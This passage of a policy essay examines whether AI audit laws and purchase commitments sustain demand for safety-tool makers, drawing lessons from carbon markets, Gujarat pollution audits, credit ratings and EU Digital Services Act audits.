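The legal requirement for frontier audits currently depends on Illinois alone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Congress overrides state audit laws before a tool has paid for itself, and a separate 20% chance that Illinois repeals its own. The requirement then has a 64% chance of surviving (0.8 × 0.8), slightly lower than the 70% in the first section's worked example. If New York and one other state adopted the same requirement, each with the same independent risk of repeal, the chance that at least one state's requirement survived would rise to 79%. Adding more states would barely raise it further, because one act of Congress could override all of their laws.

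Demand from the EU partly protects sellers against this risk. The EU's rules for Annex III uses start on December 2, 2027, and the Illinois audit requirement starts 30 days later. A company that makes software for keeping test records could sell it in both places, and a vote in Congress wouldn't affect its European customers. Software built only to check frontier developers' safety frameworks doesn't have this second market.

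### What a supplier can claim when a promise is broken

The monitoring tool from the second section costs $8 million to develop and $1 million to install. What happens if demand disappears after the supplier has spent the $8 million?

If the demand came from a law, a new legislative majority can normally repeal that law without owing the supplier anything. The law required developers to get an audit but did not guarantee sales to the companies that sell tools to auditors, and courts rarely treat hoped-for sales as property that the government must compensate for. The supplier loses its $8 million unless it can find another market.

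If the supplier had a signed contract for $10 million, it could sue the buyer for backing out. Courts usually try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. The supplier no longer has to spend $1 million on installation, so it could claim $9 million, which covers its development costs and the $1 million profit it expected. It might get less if the contract lets the buyer cancel for a small fee or if the buyer is bankrupt. A contract also protects only the sales it covers. Buyers can stop signing new contracts, as Microsoft did when it paused its carbon purchases.

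If a buyer drops a pledge that isn't a contract, the supplier usually has no more legal recourse than it would after a repeal. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, but Anthropic's stated expectation about its spending with Accenture is probably too vague to enforce.

A pledge is also easier to withdraw than a law. A chief executive can drop a pledge within a day, whereas the EU needed eight months of public negotiation to postpone a date. That gave the testing companies time to argue against parts of the plan. The American attempt to block state laws failed in the Senate. A supplier that follows the politics will often see a repeal coming early enough to cut its spending, though it may not recover what it has already spent.

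Toolmakers can also use contracts to protect themselves against changes in the law. A company selling software for the Illinois audits could ask an audit firm to sign a three-year contract with a minimum payment due even if the state repeals the requirement. The audit firm would want a discount for taking that risk, and might refuse, but it probably has other clients and so could bear the loss more easily than the toolmaker.

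## What happened to demand in compliance and voluntary carbon markets?

Companies pay roughly a hundred times as much for carbon under legal obligations as they do voluntarily, but both kinds of demand have been unstable. The price of one type of compliance credit fell by more than 95% between spring 2011 and the end of 2012. In the first half of 2026, new long-term orders for carbon credits fell by about two-thirds, mainly because one voluntary buyer, Microsoft, cut back.

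### How each market creates demand

In the most common kind of compliance market, a government caps the total emissions of a group of companies. It then auctions or gives away only enough allowances to match the cap, each permitting one ton of emissions. Every company must hand in enough allowances to cover what it emitted. In the EU, a company that falls short pays a fine of at least 100 euros a ton and still owes the missing allowances, so it can't save money by choosing the fine. An AI developer in Illinois, however, might save money by skipping its audit and paying the fine.

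Suppose a group of companies emits 1,000 tons a year and the government issues 900 allowances, so the group has to cut 100 tons. At the European price of 73 euros a ton given in the World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard*, a factory that can cut a ton for 50 euros saves 23 euros by doing that instead of buying an allowance. The firm that sells it the equipment to make the cut gains a customer, even though the law doesn't mention the equipment.

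Some compliance markets also accept carbon credits. A credit represents a ton of carbon dioxide that a project outside the cap kept out of the air or removed from it, for example by protecting a forest. Companies in the voluntary market buy credits to meet their own climate pledges or improve their image. A buyer "retires" a credit when it claims the ton, after which nobody can use the credit again. No law sets how many credits a voluntary buyer must retire.

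According to the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026), 87 carbon taxes and trading systems cover nearly 30% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They raised over $107 billion for governments in 2025. According to a summary of the report, *Carbon Pricing Covers 29% of Global Emissions and Hits Record $107 Billion*, trading systems raised more than $80 billion of this, including almost $49 billion from the EU's system.

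Carbon credits are a much smaller market. Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets*, which also draws on the World Bank, reports that buyers retired 230 million credits in 2025, down from 257 million in 2024. About 82% of retirements were voluntary. Sylvera, which rates carbon credits, gives a lower count of 168 million in its *State of Carbon Credits 2025* and values them at $1.04 billion.

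The two sums measure somewhat different things. The $107 billion went to governments, and none of it directly paid anyone for a cleaner furnace. The figure excludes what companies spent on cutting their own emissions. Most credit purchases pay a project developer or a middleman. A supplier therefore can't estimate its likely sales from the size of a compliance market, just as a maker of AI safety tools can't estimate its sales from total spending on AI audits.

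### Microsoft and the market for carbon removal

Buying durable carbon removal is the voluntary purchase most like ordering a new AI safety tool. Suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it for centuries or longer, for instance by filtering it out with machines, spreading crushed rock on fields or burying plant waste. Most of these methods were barely in use five years ago.

In 2022 Google, the payments company Stripe and others launched Frontier, an advance market commitment to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030, modelled on the one for pneumococcal vaccines. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced a second round in June 2026 that included Anthropic as a buyer and raised the total to $1.8 billion.

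Seven of Frontier's suppliers delivered about 23,000 tons in 2025, roughly twice as much as the year before, and its suppliers forecast more than 50,000 for 2026. Even at an assumed price of $500 a ton, the 2025 deliveries would have been worth $11.5 million, less than 1% of the total pledge. Frontier pays for some tons in advance, but a supplier paid only on delivery can have a large offtake contract and still run out of cash.

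Microsoft bought on a much larger scale because it had promised that by 2030 it would remove more carbon than it emits. By June 2026, companies had bought about 49 million durable removal credits for around $12 billion, and Microsoft had bought about 37 million of them, according to *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news agency CNA that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Four years earlier, the whole market was worth a few hundred million dollars.

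Published estimates of Microsoft's share of durable carbon removal purchases range from 43% to 96%, mostly because they cover different periods. For all purchases to date, CNA's June report gives 75%, and *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) gives 78.5% in April. Both figures come from CDR.fyi, which tracks these purchases.

Microsoft's share was higher for 2025 alone, at 87% according to ESG Dive and about 90% according to ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases*. Estimates from the research firm BloombergNEF are higher still. A post on longform.social cites its figure as 93%, including forest projects, and a story carried by the Miami Herald cites 96%. For the first quarter of 2026, ESG Dive reports 56%, while Decarbonfuse's *Carbon removal posts record Q1 in 2026* reports 43%. Deals disclosed late might explain that gap. By any of these estimates, suppliers depended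 on one customer to a degree that would worry most investors.

In early April 2026, Microsoft employees began phoning carbon removal suppliers and told at least three that the company was shelving contracts still under negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, denied that the programme had ended. She described a change of pace and a "disciplined approach" in S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026).

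Microsoft still agreed in June to buy nearly 37,000 tons from the Indian company Alt Carbon (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). That is about a thousandth of what it had already ordered.

The reasons for the pause aren't settled. Microsoft employees told one supplier that the motive was financial, according to the Miami Herald. Changemakr's *The math behind Microsoft's plan to pause carbon removal purchases* suggests that the company may already own enough credits to meet its target, and CNA reports Microsoft saying much the same. If so, voluntary demand can end even when a buyer keeps its promise in full, because the buyer then needs no more credits. A government, by contrast, can sustain demand by lowering a cap every year.

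### Signed contracts and new orders

Microsoft's pause in carbon removal purchases affected suppliers with signed contracts very differently from those still negotiating. In Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow*, Giana Amador, who runs the industry's trade group, points out that Microsoft has committed to tens of millions of tons and that suppliers have delivered little of that so far. She thinks the shortage of projects able to deliver at scale is a bigger problem than the shortage of buyers.

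Rink's figures support the first point. Microsoft and Frontier's members account for 83% of the durable removal that buyers have contracted but only 10% of what suppliers have delivered. Suppliers have delivered about 3% of the whole market's contracted tons, so they have delivered less than half a percent of what Microsoft and Frontier's members contracted. The suppliers therefore have years of work ahead for a customer that has mostly stopped placing orders. A low rate at this stage doesn't mean that they have failed, because most of those contracts are long-term.

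New orders fell by 65% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Sylvera's *Carbon Market Data Snapshot Q2 2026* (2026), which tracks publicly announced offtakes of all kinds, including forests. Microsoft's orders fell from 54.1 million tons to 9.5 million, while other buyers' rose from 6.9 million to 12 million.

The Australian energy producer Woodside accounted for half of the 12 million tons. Orders from buyers other than Microsoft and the next-largest buyer in each period also rose, from about 3.9 million tons to 6 million.

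This growth did not help suppliers of the more expensive technologies. Microsoft had been nearly the only large buyer of carbon removal from power plants that burn plant matter and capture the carbon dioxide. Its orders fell by 90%, while orders from other buyers stayed roughly flat at 0.8 million tons. Orders for carbon removal by machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air fell by 93%. Biochar, a charcoal-like material that is cheaper to make, did well. A specialised supplier can therefore lose almost its whole market while the wider industry gains buyers.

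Demand for ordinary carbon credits, like demand for carbon removal, depends heavily on one buyer. Retirements of ordinary credits fell by 9 million in the first half of 2026, and Sylvera attributes about two-thirds of the drop to the oil company Shell, which cut its retirements from 6.7 million credits to under half a million.

### Can voluntary demand grow large enough?

*Private demand cannot scale carbon sequestration* (Burgess, 2026), a post summarising a working paper, argues that private demand for carbon credits is real but will always be small compared with what the climate needs. Many climate scenarios assume that the world will store billions of tons of carbon a year by 2050, which would probably cost at least a trillion dollars a year at today's prices.

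The paper examines four incentives. A company may buy credits as marketing, but the world's 2,000 largest companies spent about $4 trillion on marketing in 2025, while all buyers together spent about $1 billion on retired credits. Raising carbon spending to $1 trillion would take a quarter of those marketing budgets. Consumers might punish companies that don't buy credits, but they would have to accept much higher prices for decades, and surveys of what people will pay suggest they are unlikely to. Banks and investors could insist that companies buy, but at this scale they would have to coordinate so closely that they would break competition law. Finally, some projects partly pay for themselves, as when a restored mangrove forest increases the catch of nearby fisheries, but the number of such projects is limited.

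This argument about scale is strong, and the main supporters of voluntary buying don't really dispute it. Clean Air Task Force's *It's not about Microsoft* (2026) calls voluntary purchases important for getting a young industry started but says they cannot be the main way to expand it. Frontier itself estimates that the industry will eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from governments.

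In its defence, Frontier argues that early buyers made later public demand possible. About a dozen companies were working on carbon removal in 2022, and there are now hundreds. There were then no independent registries or measurement rules for permanent removal, but suppliers have since made verified deliveries by every major method. More than 350 new corporate buyers have bought a combined total of almost four million tons. Frontier lists nine jurisdictions that have passed laws to support demand, including Japan, Canada and the EU.

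Frontier is describing its own achievements, and some of them would have happened without it, since Microsoft and government research programmes were also spending money at the time. But registries and measurement rules are shared goods, so no single supplier had much reason to pay for them. They would plausibly have come later if no buyers had been waiting.

Frontier also now requires every deal to have a clear path to lasting demand from a compliance market, industrial regulation or direct government purchases, so that someone is ready to pay for the carbon removal when Frontier's contract ends. It will concentrate on about 10 to 15 large projects, with contracts of eight to ten years, and favour places that have already passed a carbon removal policy or are likely to.

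It isn't clear how strict the rule will be, because the same announcement also refers only to "prioritizing" such projects, and Frontier will continue to fund early ideas through grants and smaller purchases. Even so, a group of companies that set out to prove the value of voluntary buying now wants evidence of future demand from legal requirements or public buyers before it signs a large contract.

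Public demand will have little time to replace voluntary purchases. A ten-year contract signed in 2026 ends in 2036, and Frontier expects public demand to reach only single-digit billions of dollars a year by the mid-2030s. Rink doubts that policy can replace purchases on Microsoft's scale before 2029. More than 70% of the suppliers that told CDR.fyi they were looking for finance needed it within three to six months.

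### The collapse of Clean Development Mechanism credits

The history of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is relevant to suppliers who are waiting for legal demand. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that took effect in 2005, developers who built emissions-cutting projects in poorer countries could receive a credit from a United Nations board for each ton of emissions cut. Richer countries could count the credits towards their targets. Most of the demand came from companies in the EU's trading system, which could use credits in place of some of their allowances.

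The credits sold for more than 20 euros in 2008 and about 13 euros in the spring of 2011. The price fell to around 4 euros by the end of 2011 and to below 50 cents a year later.

The need for credits fell even though the EU's cap and fines remained in force. A recession had cut industrial output, so European companies emitted less than the EU had expected and had allowances to spare. The EU also limited the total number of credits that companies could use up to 2020 to roughly 1.6 billion. A credit within that limit was worth nearly as much as an allowance, but any credit beyond it was worth almost nothing to a European company. The price could therefore fall far once traders expected supply to exceed the limit.

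Supply was growing fast, and the UN board issued its billionth credit in 2012. The EU had decided that from 2013 it would refuse credits from certain industrial gas projects and from new projects outside the poorest countries. Developers hurried to finish before the rules changed, which added to the glut. No other buyers took up the surplus, because the United States had never joined the Kyoto Protocol, Canada withdrew from it, and Japan and Russia refused to take on new targets after 2012.

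A project that produced 100,000 credits a year would have earned 1.3 million euros at the early 2011 price and 40,000 euros at 40 cents a credit. The UN board required an outside auditor to verify a project's reductions before it issued credits. If verifying a year's reductions cost, say, 20,000 euros, the audit would have taken half the income at the lower price. Many developers stopped requesting credits, and the audit firms lost that work. The audit requirement remained, but it applied only to developers who still wanted to sell credits, which had become nearly worthless.

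The price of European allowances also collapsed, from nearly 30 euros in 2008 to under 5 euros in 2013. It recovered after the EU began to withhold surplus allowances in 2019, and is now 73 euros, far above its earlier peak. EU lawmakers could rescue their own market without helping its outside suppliers, and CDM credits never recovered because the EU stopped accepting any international credits after 2020.

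An AI toolmaker could end up like those suppliers. Illinois might keep its audit requirement for decades, but the toolmaker would still lose its sales if the state's regulators or the auditors' professional bodies decided that the kind of automated test it sells no longer counts as evidence.

### Airlines and a deadline in 2028

The largest new source of legal demand for credits is CORSIA, the United Nations scheme for international aviation. Airlines must buy credits to offset international flight emissions above a fixed baseline. Governments agreed to the scheme in 2016. Its first phase covers flights from 2024 to 2026, and airlines have until January 2028 to retire the credits they owe for that phase.

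Airlines have been slow to retire eligible credits. Sylvera reports that they retired 14,000 in 2025 and 502,000 in the first half of 2026, and it expects them to need about 163 million for the phase. By mid-2026 they had met about 0.3% of that expected demand, with a year and a half left, so a supplier that counted on steady sales from 2024 would have had a long wait.

Sellers also struggle to meet the conditions. The country that hosts the project must authorise the sale in a letter. It must also promise not to count the same reductions towards its own climate target, or the seller must insure against a broken promise. Of roughly 300 million credits that might qualify, only 38 million had met these last two conditions. Like the would-be assessors of biometric AI in the EU, these sellers can't do business until a government acts.

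The shortage has raised prices. CORSIA credits have sold for $15 to $22 since September 2025, while most other credits sold for $1 to $14, according to Down To Earth. Sylvera's middle forecast for the price at the deadline is $33.

But in July 2026 Sylvera named three developments that could reduce demand below 163 million credits. The conflict between the United States and Iran could cut it by up to 9%. The EU could cut it by up to 24% if it moved more flights into its own trading system. American airlines could cut it by about another 18% by opting out, since no American law required them to take part. If all three happened and the cuts were additive, demand would fall by half, to about 80 million credits.

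The American risk resembles the weakness of New York's hiring law. The UN aviation agency can't fine an airline, so the obligation depends on each government's willingness to enforce it. Governments also weaken their own carbon rules when costs rise. Canada cut its federal fuel charge to zero in April 2025, and Ireland postponed a planned carbon tax increase in 2026 because fuel had become expensive.

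### Did buyers get what they paid for?

A carbon credit is worth having only if the project cut emissions that would otherwise have happened. Credits from a wind farm that its owner would have built anyway make no difference to the climate, however carefully an inspector measures its output. Researchers call a reduction "additional" if it depended on the money from credits.

Compliance credits did badly on this test. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames et al., 2016), a study for the European Commission, examined the main types of CDM project. It concluded that 85% of the projects were unlikely to have produced reductions that were both additional and correctly counted, and that only 2% were very likely to have done so. Measured by the credits that the projects could supply between 2013 and 2020, the figures were 73% and 7%.

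Those judgements about likelihood are based on the economics of each type of project. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst and colleagues (2024) instead combined studies that measured effects by comparing projects with similar places or companies that had no project. The studies covered more than 2,300 projects and almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued. Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

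The sample includes both compliance and voluntary credits, and the results varied more by type of project than by type of market. Projects that destroyed HFC-23, a potent industrial greenhouse gas, achieved 68% of the reductions they claimed. Both these projects and Chinese wind farms sold mostly to compliance buyers, but the wind farms had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Among projects that sell largely to voluntary buyers, those preventing deforestation achieved 25% of their claimed reductions, and those providing efficient cooking stoves achieved 11%.

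Neither legal requirements to buy credits nor voluntary purchases produced reliable credits. Companies under a cap wanted the cheapest credit that the regulator would accept. Voluntary buyers could have been more selective, but Battocletti and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody in the voluntary market has enough reason to ensure quality. A poor credit can still bring a buyer good publicity if no journalist investigates it. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets* likewise finds that most corporate buyers have relied on cheap, low-quality credits.

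There are signs of improvement. Sylvera gave 29% of the newly issued credits it rated in the first half of 2026 one of its better grades (BBB or above), up from 13–16% in 2022–2024. Buyers also pay more for quality than they did. Highly rated credits for planting forests sold for an average of $28.55, compared with $9.12 for lower-rated ones. Sylvera sells these ratings, so it benefits if people trust them, and the ratings are predictions rather than measurements of what projects achieved. Still, its figures suggest that scandals and better information have made some voluntary buyers more careful.

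Allowances have had much less trouble with quality, because a regulator can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns without guessing what would have happened under different circumstances.

### How far does the comparison with AI audits go?

An audit law doesn't fix the quantity of testing the way an emissions cap fixes the quantity of emissions. Illinois, for example, sets the number of audits but not how much testing each must include. A power company needs an allowance for every ton it emits, even if the price of allowances doubles. But if auditors double their rates, a developer can ask for an audit half as long and still comply, provided the auditor will sign it.

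A ton of carbon dioxide is the same whoever emits it, so companies can trade allowances and suppliers can look up the price of a one-ton cut. AI safety has no such unit. An hour of testing by an expert on biological weapons isn't interchangeable with an hour of automated prompts, and OpenAI can't make up for a badly tested model by paying Anthropic for extra safety work on its own models. A law could set a fixed amount, say 2,000 hours of expert testing for each new model, but developers would then have a reason to hire the cheapest experts who qualified.

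The common price also gives companies a reason to cut emissions more than they expected to. A factory that already has enough allowances to cover its emissions can cut another ton and sell the spare allowance for 73 euros. An AI developer that has passed its Illinois audit has nothing similar to sell, so it gains no legal advantage from buying a better test.

An AI safety audit is in some ways more like a carbon credit than an allowance, because its value depends on the accidents that would have happened without it, which nobody observes. The success of the EU's trading system is therefore weaker evidence for AI audit laws than the system's size suggests, and the poor record of carbon credits is a more relevant warning.

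The comparison with carbon markets is too pessimistic about voluntary demand in one respect. Burgess's argument depends on the enormous cost of storing billions of tons of carbon, and AI safety tools need far less money. A billion dollars a year is far too little for the climate, but it is about 190 times the $5.25 million that the Illinois audits might bring toolmakers, using the middle estimate and assuming a quarter of fees is spent on tools. A few developers could support a whole industry of toolmakers at a cost they would hardly notice, although the toolmakers would then be as vulnerable to one company changing its mind as Microsoft's suppliers were.

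AI developers may also have a more lasting reason to buy safety tools than companies have to buy carbon removal. Microsoft's interest in carbon removal can end when it reaches its target, because burying carbon in Iceland does nothing for its daily business. A developer whose monitoring software catches faults every week will probably renew the subscription even without a pledge. Tools that guard only against rare catastrophes are more like carbon removal, because they do little for the developer's daily business.

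## Does a legally required audit reward good auditing?

A legally required audit usually doesn't reward good auditing if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, because a careless report satisfies the law as well as a careful one until somebody checks. Suppose one firm offers an Illinois developer a thorough audit for $3 million, including $750,000 of testing software, and a rival offers to read the developer's documents and sign a report for $1 million. If the state would accept either report, the developer saves $2 million by hiring the rival and is less likely to hear bad news. The company that makes the testing software loses the sale, even though the developer has obeyed the law.

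Reputation could counter this if customers and investors trust some auditors more than others. But an auditor can also profit from a reputation for leniency. The best evidence on the problem comes from factories in India, where researchers changed how auditors got work and how they were paid.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules look strict. Auditors need scientific qualifications, can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

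In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups.

| | Ordinary system (240 factories) | Reformed system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
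| Who paid? | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Did anyone check the readings? | Only once, near the end, without warning the auditors | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% throughout |

The ordinary fee was less than the cost of proper measurement, which was roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the experiment. Auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

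The repeat measurements confirmed that the ordinary reports were unreliable. Auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust and soot, they reported 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit and 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with the 14% that the colleges found there.

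Factories then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the reformed system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, since the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Those factories had the most reason to cut because they faced the harshest penalties. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up more than 70% of the regulator's responses to readings over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of its responses to readings below one and a half times the limit.

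The size of the pollution effect is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system account for part of the estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. They give good reasons to think those readings were real, such as the factories' long records of violations.

The most useful result for a toolmaker is that the reform could bring laboratories more business without increasing the number of audits. Roughly 70% of factories submitted an audit under either system, but auditors now had a reason to measure. The researchers estimate that an auditor who did the work properly had to spend about 20,000 rupees more per factory on collecting and analysing samples.

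### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment shows what random assignment, central payment and repeat checks achieved together, but not what any of them would have achieved alone, because every factory in the reformed system got all three. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories (473) to test each part separately.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at factories under the reformed system. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring better firms, or from firms having more money to spend in general.

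There is also weaker evidence for two of the parts. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. The researchers introduced the bonuses for every auditor in the reformed system at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. When the colleges checked factories in the ordinary system near the end, auditors there also became more accurate just after one of their readings was checked, probably because they realised more checks might follow.

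The parts also seem to depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money, or hand some back to the factory. If factories still choose their auditors, they will keep favoring lenient ones even when somebody checks a fifth of the readings. A legislature that copied only the random assignment probably wouldn't see an 80% fall in false reports.

### What credit ratings add

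Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. For decades, financial regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds and kept some investors from buying lower-rated ones. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that agencies were therefore selling "regulatory licences". A borrower would pay for a top grade because it allowed those investors to buy the bond, even if the grade gave them little information about it. Agencies could keep their customers after serious mistakes, as long as regulators still accepted their grades.

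Opp, Opp and Harris turn this into a mathematical model in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an agency can check 100 bonds for $1 each, and 60 of them are sound. Investors will pay $5 more for a bond they know is sound, and the agency collects that $5 as its fee. Checking all 100 bonds earns the agency 60 × $5 − $100 = $200. If it gives every bond a top grade without checking, investors see that the grade is worthless, and the agency earns nothing.

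Now a regulation makes any top-rated bond worth R dollars more to banks, and the agency collects that extra value as well. The agency earns 200 + 60R dollars if it checks the bonds and 100R dollars if it gives every bond a top grade. If R is more than 5, the agency makes more money by not checking.

In the full model, such regulation always increases the number of highly rated bonds, but it can make ratings either more or less informative. The agency stops gathering information only when the regulatory advantage is large. A small advantage might make ratings more informative where closer checking would uncover more bonds that deserve a top grade, because the agency now earns a larger fee on each of them.

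There is real-world evidence that the regulatory advantage matters. In 2003 American regulators began accepting grades from a fourth agency, DBRS. Kisgen and Strahan found that companies' borrowing costs then moved in the direction their DBRS grades implied, although the grades contained no new information.

Others put more blame on who pays for ratings. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2011) reviews the research on how ratings became inflated and agrees with those who see payment by the borrower as the fundamental cause. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The gap was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, a pattern that a regulatory licence alone wouldn't produce.

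The two explanations are compatible, and Illinois meets the main conditions for both, because the law requires developers to buy an audit and they choose the auditor. For now a clean audit report saves a developer little more than a fine and some bad publicity, so the equivalent of R is small. It would grow if the audit requirements that Brundage and colleagues want in government purchasing included a clean report, or if insurers and banks relied on one. Greater demand for audits would then come with more pressure for clean reports. That isn't a decisive reason to avoid such rules, since Efing (2013), another theoretical paper, finds the largest benefits when regulators keep rules based on ratings and also discipline the rating agencies.

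### Audits of the largest online platforms

The existing audit most similar to a frontier AI audit is the yearly one required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and covers topics such as advertising to children and the risks of recommendation algorithms. The audited company commissions and pays for the audit (Zornetta 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). Article 37 of the DSA bans conflicts of interest, requires auditors to have technical expertise and limits how long they can keep the same client.

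The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The consulting firm FTI audited X. Holistic AI, a specialist in testing algorithms and one of the busiest auditors under New York's hiring law, carried out the remaining audit, of Wikipedia, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025).

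The accounting firms used their usual methods. KPMG reports that 17 of the first audits followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for checking information other than financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors mainly confirmed that a control existed and worked at one point in time, which suits an accounting ledger better than an algorithm that keeps learning. The public reports leave out confidential annexes, so the auditors may have done more than the researchers could see.

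One rule that Solarova and colleagues examined bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditor accepted the ages users had entered as meeting that test. YouTube's auditor concluded that the platform sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but published no accuracy figure. On another rule, TikTok's auditor admitted that it couldn't tell whether users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year. The researchers noticed that auditors who admitted such limits tended to give negative conclusions, while unsupported claims of success led to positive ones.

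Samples were often small. EY's reports describe testing 25 cases when more than 250 were available. If a platform mishandles 5% of users' complaints, a random sample of 25 will contain no mishandled complaint 28% of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). That risk might be acceptable for a minor paperwork rule, but not for a safeguard that has to work almost every time.

The platforms also supplied many of the criteria, so a platform can pass by meeting a standard it set for itself. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's report on Facebook mostly repeated the wording of the law and added Facebook's own definition of any vague term. Facebook had decided, for example, that handling an appeal "without undue delay" meant within 72 hours. EY's contract ruled out giving opinions on what the law means. Similarly, the 2025 audit of Google Play made Google responsible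 for legal interpretations and benchmarks (Google, 2025).

EY went further in its YouTube audit, declining to give any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. The EU's detailed rules for these audits let auditors avoid much of the work of examining algorithms, because they require tests only when the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after other checks. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. A toolmaker could sell software for this, but an auditor who has no reasonable doubts doesn't need to buy it.

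Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) report in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that every first-round audit report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, as did 19 of the 21 published in the second round. Negative conclusions fell from 11% of all conclusions to 6% between the rounds. The three work for KPMG, which sells these audits, and they attribute the fall to better compliance, but more lenient auditing would produce the same figures. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the auditors' tests, but nobody routinely does this for DSA audits.

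X's change of auditor suggests that critical auditors risk losing clients. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on how a platform managed its wider risks to society. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those risks and hired BDO for the next round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties that the European Commission was investigating. This is only one case, and X was free to switch and may have had other reasons, but other firms saw the most critical auditor lose its client within a year.

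### How deep should an AI audit go?

A reader of a DSA report can't easily tell how much work the auditor did before writing "positive". Brundage and colleagues propose to solve this for frontier AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much the auditor had to trust the company. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions of the levels.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Access | Tools an auditor would probably need |
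|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best that developers currently give | Software for testing models, much of which exists |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the whole company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information, such as internal records and staff interviews | Secure software for searching records and comparing them with test results |
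| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Deeper access than developers can yet provide securely | Ways to check the company's records against evidence it doesn't control |
| AAL-4 | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | Enough to detect deliberate concealment | Tamper-evident logs, and proof of how the company trained a model |

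Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and say the leading developers should reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 impossible for now, for technical and organisational reasons, and want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and trials.

Illinois doesn't specify an AAL. An auditor who compares a developer's records with its safety framework might meet the legal standard with little more than AAL-1 access, and would then have no use for AAL-4 tools. A legislature also can't sensibly require AAL-4 before the tools for it exist. An audit law therefore creates the least demand for the tools that are most valuable and hardest to build.

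The same paper also argues that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance after a major change to the model. A law that adopted this idea would help toolmakers more than one that only required more audits, because someone would have to monitor the system between audits.

### Does a purchase commitment reward better tools?

Funders of a purchase commitment can refuse to pay for a tool that fails their blind test, so a supplier that does too little to make its tool accurate risks losing the whole payment. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors who skimped on measurement kept their fees.

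Gujarat's auditors had good instruments. They used the same technology and procedures as the colleges that checked them. A commitment to buy a better pollution meter would have achieved little, because factories were paying for a reading below the limit. Similarly, a purchase commitment can bring an excellent testing tool to market without giving auditors a reason to use it or report what it finds.

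AI developers also have mixed motives when they fund the purchase commitment themselves. A developer that tests its own models in private wants to find faults so that it can fix them before customers notice. But if an auditor used the same tool, it might produce evidence for fining the developer.

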